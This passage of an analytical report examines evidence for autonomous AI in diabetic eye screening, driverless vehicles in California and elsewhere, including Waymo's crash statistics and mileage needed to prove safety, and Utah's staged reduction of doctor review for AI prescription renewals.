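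These figures probably make the doctors look worse than they are. The doctors almost never raised a false alarm, with a specificity of 99.6% against EyeArt's 88.4%. This suggests they applied a stricter threshold for what counted as more than mild disease, or didn't record a few small haemorrhages that a reading centre can find in a magnified photograph. EyeArt's maker, Eyenuk, also employed three of the study's seven authors. Even so, most of the eyes that the reading centre identified as diseased did not get the right grade from a doctor, and more than a quarter of these eyes had swelling near the macula.

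A specialist who examines a patient referred after a positive result may find no disease and call the result a false alarm, even though a reading centre would have agreed with the software. A clinic that tracks false alarms by asking specialists could therefore overestimate them. The specialist would need good photographs or an OCT scan to check the result.

Many patients never have the specialist examination. If only half of the 1,000 people see an ophthalmologist, a perfect ophthalmologist would find about 50 of the 100 cases, and one with a sensitivity of 73% would find about 36. Software that tests everyone at a routine appointment would find 87. This was the best argument for accepting a test that misses one case in eight, but it depends on the test reaching people who would otherwise go unscreened. A patient who already sees a careful retina specialist every year might well be worse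 off if the software replaced that visit.

The reference standard had limits too. The OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, but the reading centre recognised it from the photographs in only six of them. The software flagged 16 of the 19. When the investigators added the OCT findings to the definition of disease, the software's sensitivity was 85.9%.

### How EyeArt and AEYE-DS compare

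Eyenuk and AEYE Health, the maker of AEYE-DS, both ran trials like the one for IDx-DR, in which graders at a reading centre assessed wider photographs. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies of AEYE-DS, one with a desktop camera and two with a handheld one. The table's AEYE-DS figures come from the desktop study, and its EyeArt figures come from the summary of the main trial by Lim and colleagues.

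| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS, desktop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 enrolled | 893 completed | 531 screened |
| Sites | 10 primary care practices | 15 primary care, ophthalmology and retina practices | 8 clinical sites |
| Operators | Novices | Trained ophthalmic photographers | Novices |
| Unit of analysis | Person | Eye | Person |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 96% | 93.0% (83.3–97.2%) |
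| Specificity | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 88% | 91.4% (88.2–93.7%) |
| Share with a result | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Share needing drops | 24% | 13% | 12% |

EyeArt has the highest sensitivity in the table, but its results are for single eyes. A clinic refers a person if either eye looks diseased, so a person with two healthy eyes has two chances of a false alarm. If errors in the two eyes were independent, a specificity of 88% per eye would mean 77% per person. Errors in a pair of eyes tend to occur together, so the true figure is probably between the two. EyeArt's photographers were also better trained than the operators in the IDx-DR trial. The few eyes it wrongly cleared in the comparison with ophthalmologists were all at level 35, and some had haemorrhages outside the area its two photographs cover.

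The published percentages for AEYE-DS correspond to detecting 53 of 57 cases and clearing 370 of 405 people without the disease. Two more misses would have lowered the sensitivity to 89%. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE Health, present the product as more accurate than IDx-DR, but with so few cases, the difference between AEYE-DS's sensitivity of 93% and IDx-DR's 87% could easily be due to chance. The trials also recruited different patients. In the AEYE-DS study, 12.3% had more than mild disease, about half the share in the IDx-DR trial.

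In the desktop study, AEYE-DS met its goals by a stricter standard than IDx-DR did, because the lower limits of its confidence intervals were above the goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. With the handheld camera, sensitivity was 92% in one study and 93% in the other, but the lower limits were 79% and 80%. The paper describes all three studies as exceeding the goals, although the handheld sensitivity results do so only as point estimates.

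AEYE Health's main practical claim is that one photograph per eye is enough, which would save time and spare most patients dilating drops. However, Innolitics' record of the 2022 clearance lists the same percentages for two images per eye, so a buyer might want to check the claim against the FDA's summary.

A good result with one camera may not hold with another. Digital Diagnostics adapted its software to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and a narrower view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes its trial at eight primary care sites in 2023. According to Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who are competitors of the company, this version had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%, and found only 76.6% of sight-threatening cases.

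### Accuracy and unreadable photographs in ordinary clinics

In the IDx-DR trial, only 64.7% of people had usable photographs after the first attempt. The others needed one to five retries, and some needed drops. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, without using drops or letting operators replace photographs that the software had rejected.

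IDx-DR gave a result for 63.4% of these patients. The operators could not get a full set of photographs for 10.5%, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) reports a similar share, 66.7% of 1,716 patients. The Karlsburg figure is close to the first-attempt figure in the American trial, so the trial's retries and eye drops probably explain much of the difference between 63% in Karlsburg and 96% in the trial. The Karlsburg patients were also in hospital, and some already had serious eye disease, so they were harder to photograph than the people for whom the FDA authorized the device.

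A clinic cannot safely ignore the patients who got no result. Patients whose photographs the software rejected were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those it could assess. Small pupils and cataracts often made it hard to take usable photographs. Half of the 16 patients with a record of macular swelling in the left eye had no usable set. The photographer's experience also mattered. The software rejected 47% of one medical student's photographs on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months. Staff at a small clinic that tests a few patients a month may never get past the beginner's stage.

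When IDx-DR gave a result in Karlsburg, it matched an ophthalmologist's dilated examination in 54.2% of patients. It rated the disease as more severe in 41.0% and less severe in 4.8%. This was a harder test than the American trial, because the European version of the software reports four grades instead of two results. Some of the software's higher grades may also have been correct, given how much disease the ophthalmologists missed in the EyeArt comparison. But ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs chose a lower grade than the software for 43.6% of patients, so over-referral looks like a real problem. Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise the software, especially to catch false alarms.

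A system's measured accuracy can depend as much on the reference standard as on the software. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded the photographs by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR detected 91% of cases that needed referral under one set and 68% under the other. A clinic comparing products by their published sensitivities first needs to check that the studies defined disease the same way.

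EyeArt's results also vary between places. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025), a pilot study in Oslo, reported a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 83.0% for referable disease. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), which covered 498 people in the Canary Islands, reported 100% and 93.5%. The Oslo study measured EyeArt against a British Diabetic Association standard of at least 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. None of the three American devices reached 95% specificity in the trials in the table above.

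Stored photographs allow much larger studies. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (2019), Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues ran an earlier version of EyeArt on images from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 primary care clinics. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review, gives the results as 91.3% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity. A sample this large leaves little random error in those figures. However, the software analysed the images after the visits, so the study cannot show how a clinic would have handled a rejected photograph or a positive result.

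Two studies from India show why software that accepts more photographs as usable is not necessarily better. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), which covered 45 clinical sites, reports that software called ARDA rejected 20.9% of photographs as unusable for grading retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that software in a public clinic accepted 99.5% of photographs, including 46 of the 50 that human graders thought unusable. That software found 78.9% of referable disease and only 26.5% of macular swelling. Neither product is one of the FDA-cleared devices discussed above, but the same trade-off applies to all of them. If they reject too many photographs, patients are sent to specialists needlessly, but if they reject too few, they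 may clear people whose retinas were not properly visible.

### Whether patients benefit

An accurate test helps a patient only if she takes it, sees a specialist when the software refers her, and receives treatment that works. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most evidence for AI screening concerns diagnostic accuracy, and that few trials have measured patient outcomes. Several studies have nonetheless tested the steps between a correct result and treatment.

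*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21, who were younger than the device's authorization allows. Abràmoff was a co-author. One group took the autonomous test during a visit to a diabetes clinic. The other received a referral to an eye care provider and an explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the second.

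Much of that difference comes from the design, since the first group only had to stay in the clinic for a few more minutes. Follow-up after the test is more informative. The software flagged 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw an eye care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the control group, but people who have just heard that something is wrong have a stronger reason to go than people due for a routine check.

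Almost the same number of people saw a specialist in each group, 16 in the AI group and 18 in the control group. None of the 18 had diabetic eye disease. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which corresponds to about ten true cases and 15 false alarms. The autonomous test therefore found about ten cases that would probably have gone unnoticed for longer, and specialists did not have to see many more young people.

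Getting the result immediately may persuade some patients to seek follow-up care. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients who received immediate AI results followed up on their referral, compared with 39.6% in the control group. An American study found a larger difference, with 35.5% of patients in a programme that used AI attending a follow-up appointment within three months, against 12% in a comparison group. However, this study is weak evidence about autonomous decisions, because *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), the systematic review that describes it, classes it as a cohort study in which AI assisted human graders.

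These rates make the benefit much smaller than accuracy alone would suggest. Of the 87 cases the software would find among 1,000 people, 56 would reach a specialist at the rate Wolf and colleagues observed, and only 31 at the American study's rate of 35.5%. Either result could still be better than ordinary referral. If only 22% of people with the disease went for an examination, an ophthalmologist would see 22 of the 100 and might miss the disease in some of them. This calculation gives only a rough estimate of the loss because it combines adults with adolescents and different health systems.

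Screening software could also save specialists' time. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Spanish study of more than 42,000 patients in which software called NaIA-RD helped family doctors read retinal photographs. When used autonomously, it cut the clinicians' workload to less than a quarter and missed no sight-threatening cases. Savings that large would matter at a hospital like the one in Karlsburg, where an ophthalmologist is available only once a week. The savings would shrink if the software had to refer a third of patients because it could not read their photographs.

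The trials in young people and in Rwanda counted examinations and appointments but did not measure whether patients kept their sight. The case for that benefit rests on older evidence, including an estimate cited by Hunfeld and colleagues that screening and early treatment reduce the risk of blindness from diabetic retinopathy by about 56%. It is reasonable to expect a similar benefit when software finds the same disease and patients receive the same treatment, but not for patients who never attend the follow-up appointment.

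Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, argue that autonomous systems account for less than 0.1% of diabetic eye screenings in the United States, even though insurers pay for the test. They blame long procedures, the need for eye drops and the cost of desktop cameras, problems their own product is meant to solve. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats Digital Diagnostics' statement that more than 1,000 clinics have its system. Both figures could be correct if most of those clinics test very few patients.

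## Proving safety when no trial is large enough: driverless vehicles

IDx could measure how often its software missed retinopathy because misses were fairly common, at 25 among 198 people with the disease. Road deaths are far rarer. The United States had about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a company could test a driverless car for years without a death and still not know whether it was as safe as a human driver. California therefore grants permission in stages and asks for other kinds of evidence besides test miles.

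### California's permits in order

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for driverless testing and for deployment, which means operating on public roads outside a test programme. It adopted new rules for all three on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, and prepare a structured safety case.

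A company starts with a trained test driver in the driver's seat, who watches the road and takes over when necessary. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to have already tested the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain, and to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them.

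A light vehicle needs 50,000 miles with a safety driver to qualify for driverless testing. The company has to drive them in autonomous mode on public roads throughout the operational design domain, so it can't collect them all on one easy route. Trucks and other vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more need 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may come from outside California. In its application, the company also reports the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures.

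In driverless testing, nobody sits in the driver's seat, but people still help the car remotely. A remote assistant can advise a stuck car or give it a new goal, and a remote driver can steer and brake it. The company has to state the average and maximum connection delay between the car and its assistants. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres in a second, so it has to handle a sudden emergency by itself.

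Deployment requires another 50,000 miles, this time driverless, or another 500,000 for heavy vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to approve a complete application if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", as Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, points out. The DMV must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving vehicles that need no driver.

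A testing permit lasts two years, but a deployment permit does not expire. A company must apply again if it wants to add an area, a type of road or more hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For a light vehicle, each of these applications requires at least 25,000 test miles.

Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission before they can charge fares. The commission's deployment programme, created in 2020, requires regular trip data and a plan to protect passengers, who may be alone in a car with no driver. The commission approved Cruise's night service in 2022. In August 2023 it allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour, about two months before the DMV suspended Cruise. The DMV's new rules do not change the commission's requirements.

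| Stage | Minimum miles to qualify, light vehicle | Minimum miles to qualify, heavy vehicle | Passenger fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None on public roads | None on public roads | No |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver | No |
| Driverless deployment | A further 50,000 without a driver | A further 500,000 without a driver | Only with a utilities commission permit |

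### What 50,000 miles can show

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety by driving alone. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, starts with the easiest case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. By the rule of three, the distance it needs to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one is

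3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. At the more recent 2024 American rate of about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance falls slightly, to 250 million miles.

California's 50,000 miles are about 1/5,500 of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. If a car completes them without a death, its true death rate could still be 5,500 times the human rate. Human drivers would cause about 0.0005 deaths on average over that distance, so practically any car would pass, even a very dangerous one. Heavy vehicles need one million miles before deployment, and one that completes them without a death could still have a death rate about 275 times the human average.

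Fifty thousand miles of driving provide little evidence even about ordinary crashes. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about 0.1 per 50,000 miles. A driver of average skill would have a 91% chance of covering that distance without a crash, and a driver who crashed three times as often would still have a 75% chance. The mileage requirement mainly ensures that a car has driven on the streets where it will operate, and that engineers have some hard braking and system failures to study.

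If a company wants to claim more than a clean record, the distance it must drive grows quickly. The next table gives Kalra and Paddock's estimates, all at 95% confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the fleet has none at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
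| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate. The uncertainty in a count of x random events is roughly 1.96 × √x, so an uncertainty of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, so requiring this evidence before approval would mean waiting for about 96 people to die.

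*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimate, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock used an exact formula there, and it hardly affects the estimates in billions, which assume dozens of deaths. But it matters a great deal for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. If the true death rate were 80% lower, the normal approximation would give about 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, over which the fleet could have up to two deaths and still pass. A fleet with that lower death rate would pass about 87% of the time.

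Those 580 million miles are far fewer than 11 billion, and a large commercial fleet can drive them. But no company can do so before its first permit, so the DMV has to decide on other grounds whether to grant one.

### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to test. Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars at night on dry city streets with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. One of its claims is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk to pedestrians who cross in front of them. A case for that claim might look like this.

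| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead | At 30 mph it travels about 7 metres before the brakes act and 15 metres while braking, 22 in total | Brake tests; logs of the software's reaction time |
| It almost never fails to see an adult at 40 metres | It saw all the pedestrians in 3,000 independent encounters, so the miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 | Recorded night drives, with pedestrians marked by people who didn't see the software's output |
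| It remains safe if a sensor fails | Another type of sensor covers the same area, and the car pulls over if either one stops working | Track tests in which engineers switch sensors off |
| It doesn't drive in conditions that these tests left out | It detects rain and fog and ends the trip at a safe place | Tests in bad weather; records of trips that ended early |

All four claims could be true and the car could still hit someone. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead, the car detects her at once, brakes as designed and hits her at about 20 miles per hour. The case needs a fifth claim, for example that the car slows to 20 miles per hour beside a row of parked cars, since it could then stop in about 11 metres. Much of a reviewer's work is finding such omissions, and more evidence for the original four claims would not reveal this one.

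The DMV's version covers much more than pedestrians. Applicants must address 14 elements, including the intended use, testing, maintenance, remote assistance, cybersecurity, emergency crews and misuse by passengers. They must also describe evidence on five areas of safety, including the safety of the AI. The DMV kept this requirement although some companies objected that it went beyond industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases.

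California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so the DMV asks manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they used. It also asks them to describe how the evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be highly technical and very long. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts.

A safety case gives the company a lot of control over what the reviewer sees, because the company chooses the claims, runs the tests and writes the summary. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, an outside firm held the results until they were final, and independent readers supplied the correct answers. A safety case can include independent checks like these, but the format doesn't require them. The DMV's decision will depend heavily on whether its staff have the time and skill to ask for the underlying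 data.

### Adding simulated miles

Simulation lets engineers study dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. Suppose pedestrians step out at close range once every 100,000 miles. A company runs 10,000 simulated versions of the event, varying the distance, the walking speed and the light, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them. The estimated crash rate is then

(1/100,000) × (20/10,000) = 1 crash per 50 million miles.

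The computer might produce this result overnight. But if pedestrians actually step out five times as often, the true rate is one crash per 10 million miles, and simulating the event more times won't correct the error. The company needs road data to know how often each situation arises, and it must have thought of a situation to simulate it.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator meant to generate realistic traffic continuously instead of using a fixed list of situations. Its developers tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. It averaged 4.16 vehicle crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate the paper uses, 1.86 crashes per million miles.

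The test made the software's job easier by supplying the exact positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. However, simulated traffic may be less predictable or less cooperative than real drivers, which would make the crash rate too high. A regulator could check this by measuring whether simulated human drivers in the same simulator crash about as often as real ones. The result for Autoware is not evidence about the commercial systems on California's roads, but it shows that a simulator can expose a badly unsafe system within 936 hours of computing, before anyone takes it out on the street.

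### Waymo's crashes compared with those of human drivers

Once a company has a large fleet on the road, researchers can compare its crashes directly with those of human drivers. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the most data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, and 200 million by February 2026.

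Waymo's main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven through the end of January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and compared them with human crash data for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

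*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the study also split crashes into eleven types, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the eleven types was significantly more common for Waymo, but this is weak reassurance for the rarer types, because a small increase in a type with few expected crashes might not be detected.

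An earlier study by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. In March 2026, newer figures on Waymo's own website showed 82% fewer crashes with injuries (544 fewer) and 92% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (35 fewer). The latter implies about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 38. Three could easily occur by chance if the true average were one or eight, so the reduction might be anywhere from about 77% to 98%, a large improvement even at the low end.

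Kusano and several co-authors work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result. They chose which outcomes to measure, the benchmark and the adjustments. Anyone can check the crash reports, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo and human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report than human drivers, 81% fewer with injuries and 85% fewer involving a single vehicle. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

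To compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, the researchers had to decide which of Waymo's crashes would have been reported to the police. The institute estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported, whereas companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's figures for Phoenix, found that 40% of the company's collisions there changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and judged that only 22% would normally have led to a police report. Of those, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. If the researchers had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would double to 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

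The institute could not do the same for Cruise, which had 50 such crashes, because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage. Companies must report crashes, but federal rules generally don't require them to report mileage, so the independent study also depended on data that Waymo chose to provide. California's new rules require companies to report miles, which should make later comparisons easier.

Waymo's advantage also varied between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few crashes. An official in San Francisco would learn more from the 35% than from the combined 68%, and an official in a new city can't safely assume either. The type of road matters too. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction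 sites, a problem that a good record on city streets would not reveal.

Insurance claims avoid some of the reporting problems, because an injured person has a reason to claim whether or not the police came. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, many of which brake automatically in an emergency, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's cars are newer than the average private car, but the small difference between the two comparisons suggests that vehicle age explains little of the result. The injury estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two claims, compared with 26 expected at the general population's rate, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly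 72% to 99%.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Any reported injury | 80% lower | Waymo |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% lower | Swiss Re and Waymo |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower (87–99%) | Waymo |
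| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes the police would normally record | 68% lower | IIHS, with Waymo's mileage |

These benchmarks include people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. They are reasonable for judging whether replacing average traffic with driverless cars would reduce injuries, but a sober, attentive person who takes a robotaxi instead of driving herself needs a stricter benchmark. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If we remove those deaths but keep the miles, the human rate falls from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 466 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. The true rate for sober drivers would be slightly higher, since drunk drivers account for some of the miles.

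There have been too few deaths to show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Even if Waymo's first 200 million miles had involved no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would have been 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. In fact, at least one person died in a crash involving a Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell into the road and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. Few people would blame the software, but the human benchmark includes deaths of this kind, so a fair comparison has to count it.

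The large drop in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, but doesn't show by how much. Deaths in human-driven cars are concentrated in fast and drunk driving, while deaths in driverless cars might come from a rare software fault that had caused few minor injuries beforehand. More miles will help. Waymo added about 29 million in the first weeks of 2026, more than Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical test fleet would drive in a year. At that pace it would reach 580 million miles in early 2028. By then the software and the roads it drives on will have changed, so the early miles will be weaker evidence of how safe the current cars are.

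### How other regulators set the standard

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards tests whether software can drive, and a company needs no federal permission to add driving software to an ordinary car that meets them. NHTSA has long encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary and the agency doesn't approve them. This is partly why California's compulsory safety case is such a large change.

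A vehicle without a steering wheel or mirrors may fail to meet a standard that assumes a human driver. Its maker can then apply to NHTSA for an exemption, usually by showing that the vehicle is about as safe overall as one that complies. An ordinary exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro received one in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people. In August 2025 the agency exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, for demonstrations only. An exemption deals with the missing equipment and is not a general finding that the software drives well.

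Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving lets vehicles operate without a driver in defined areas. The federal motor transport authority must approve the vehicle, and a state authority must separately approve the area. To be approved, the vehicle must be able to obey traffic law by itself and stop safely if it can't continue. Approval also requires that a person called the technical supervisor be able to switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but the supervisor doesn't have to watch it continuously.

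Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than average traffic, which includes drivers who are drunk or fall asleep. It is also harder to measure, since no crash database records which drivers were careful. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before that.

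An existing United Nations regulation shows how such a phrase can become a test. The lane-keeping rules under which Germany approved Drive Pilot compare the system with a model of a skilled driver when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then slows at up to about three quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. The system must avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. This standard is clear, but it covers only one of the thousands of situations that arise in city driving.

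The newer UN proposal on automated driving systems covers driving in general and would again require manufacturers to submit a safety case. Authorities would audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle, and monitoring would continue once the vehicle was in use. A UN working party completed the draft in January 2026 for a vote by its parent body that June. New UN regulations take about six months to enter into force after a vote, so this one could not apply before 2027.

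The European Union has gone further than the others by including an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate. To demonstrate that it meets this limit from its driving record alone, a fleet would have to drive 750 million miles without a death.

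| System | Standard for the driving | Who decides before use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | None specific to driving software | The manufacturer, by self-certification | In force |
| California | No unreasonable risk | DMV, plus the utilities commission for paid rides | New DMV rules since April 2026 |
| Germany | Obeys traffic law and can stop safely, in an approved area | Federal authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area | In force since July 2021 |
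| Britain | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | The government | Act passed in 2024; full system planned for late 2027 |
| European Union | No unreasonable risk, with an indicative limit on deaths | A national approval authority | In force since 2022, for small production runs |
| UN proposal | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | A national approval authority | Draft completed in January 2026 |

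## Withdrawing the human reviewer in stages: AI prescribing in Utah

Prescribing leaves more time for human review than driving does. A doctor can check a decision before the pharmacy receives it, and a bad renewal may do no harm until the patient has taken the medicine for weeks. Utah's contracts with AI companies use this time for review in three stages. Doctors first review every prescription before it goes out, then every prescription afterward, and finally only a sample.

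The software is therefore assistive in the first phase and autonomous in the second. Doctronic, the first company to take part, was still in the first phase in the summer of 2026, with a doctor approving every renewal, although news reports have described AI as renewing prescriptions in Utah without doctors since January 2026.

### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and one of its tasks is to run a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the field also signs the contract. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Each contract covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

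Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025 on the terms set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The division promised not to enforce Utah's rules on unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal, and not to discipline the doctors named on these prescriptions for relying on it. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

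A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the photograph against records in Surescripts, a national network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise a chatbot asks why she takes the medicine, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. It also asks about allergies and everything else she takes. The software then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a price of $4 per renewal.

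The software may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. A licensed clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose, so the software only has to check whether anything has changed since.

### From every case to a sample

Three of the contracts have published review schedules.

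| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewal of about 190 common medicines | Renewal of psychiatric maintenance medicines | New and repeat prescriptions for acne |
| Prior review | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Later review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
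| Final phase | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement rate required | No figure in the October 2025 contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

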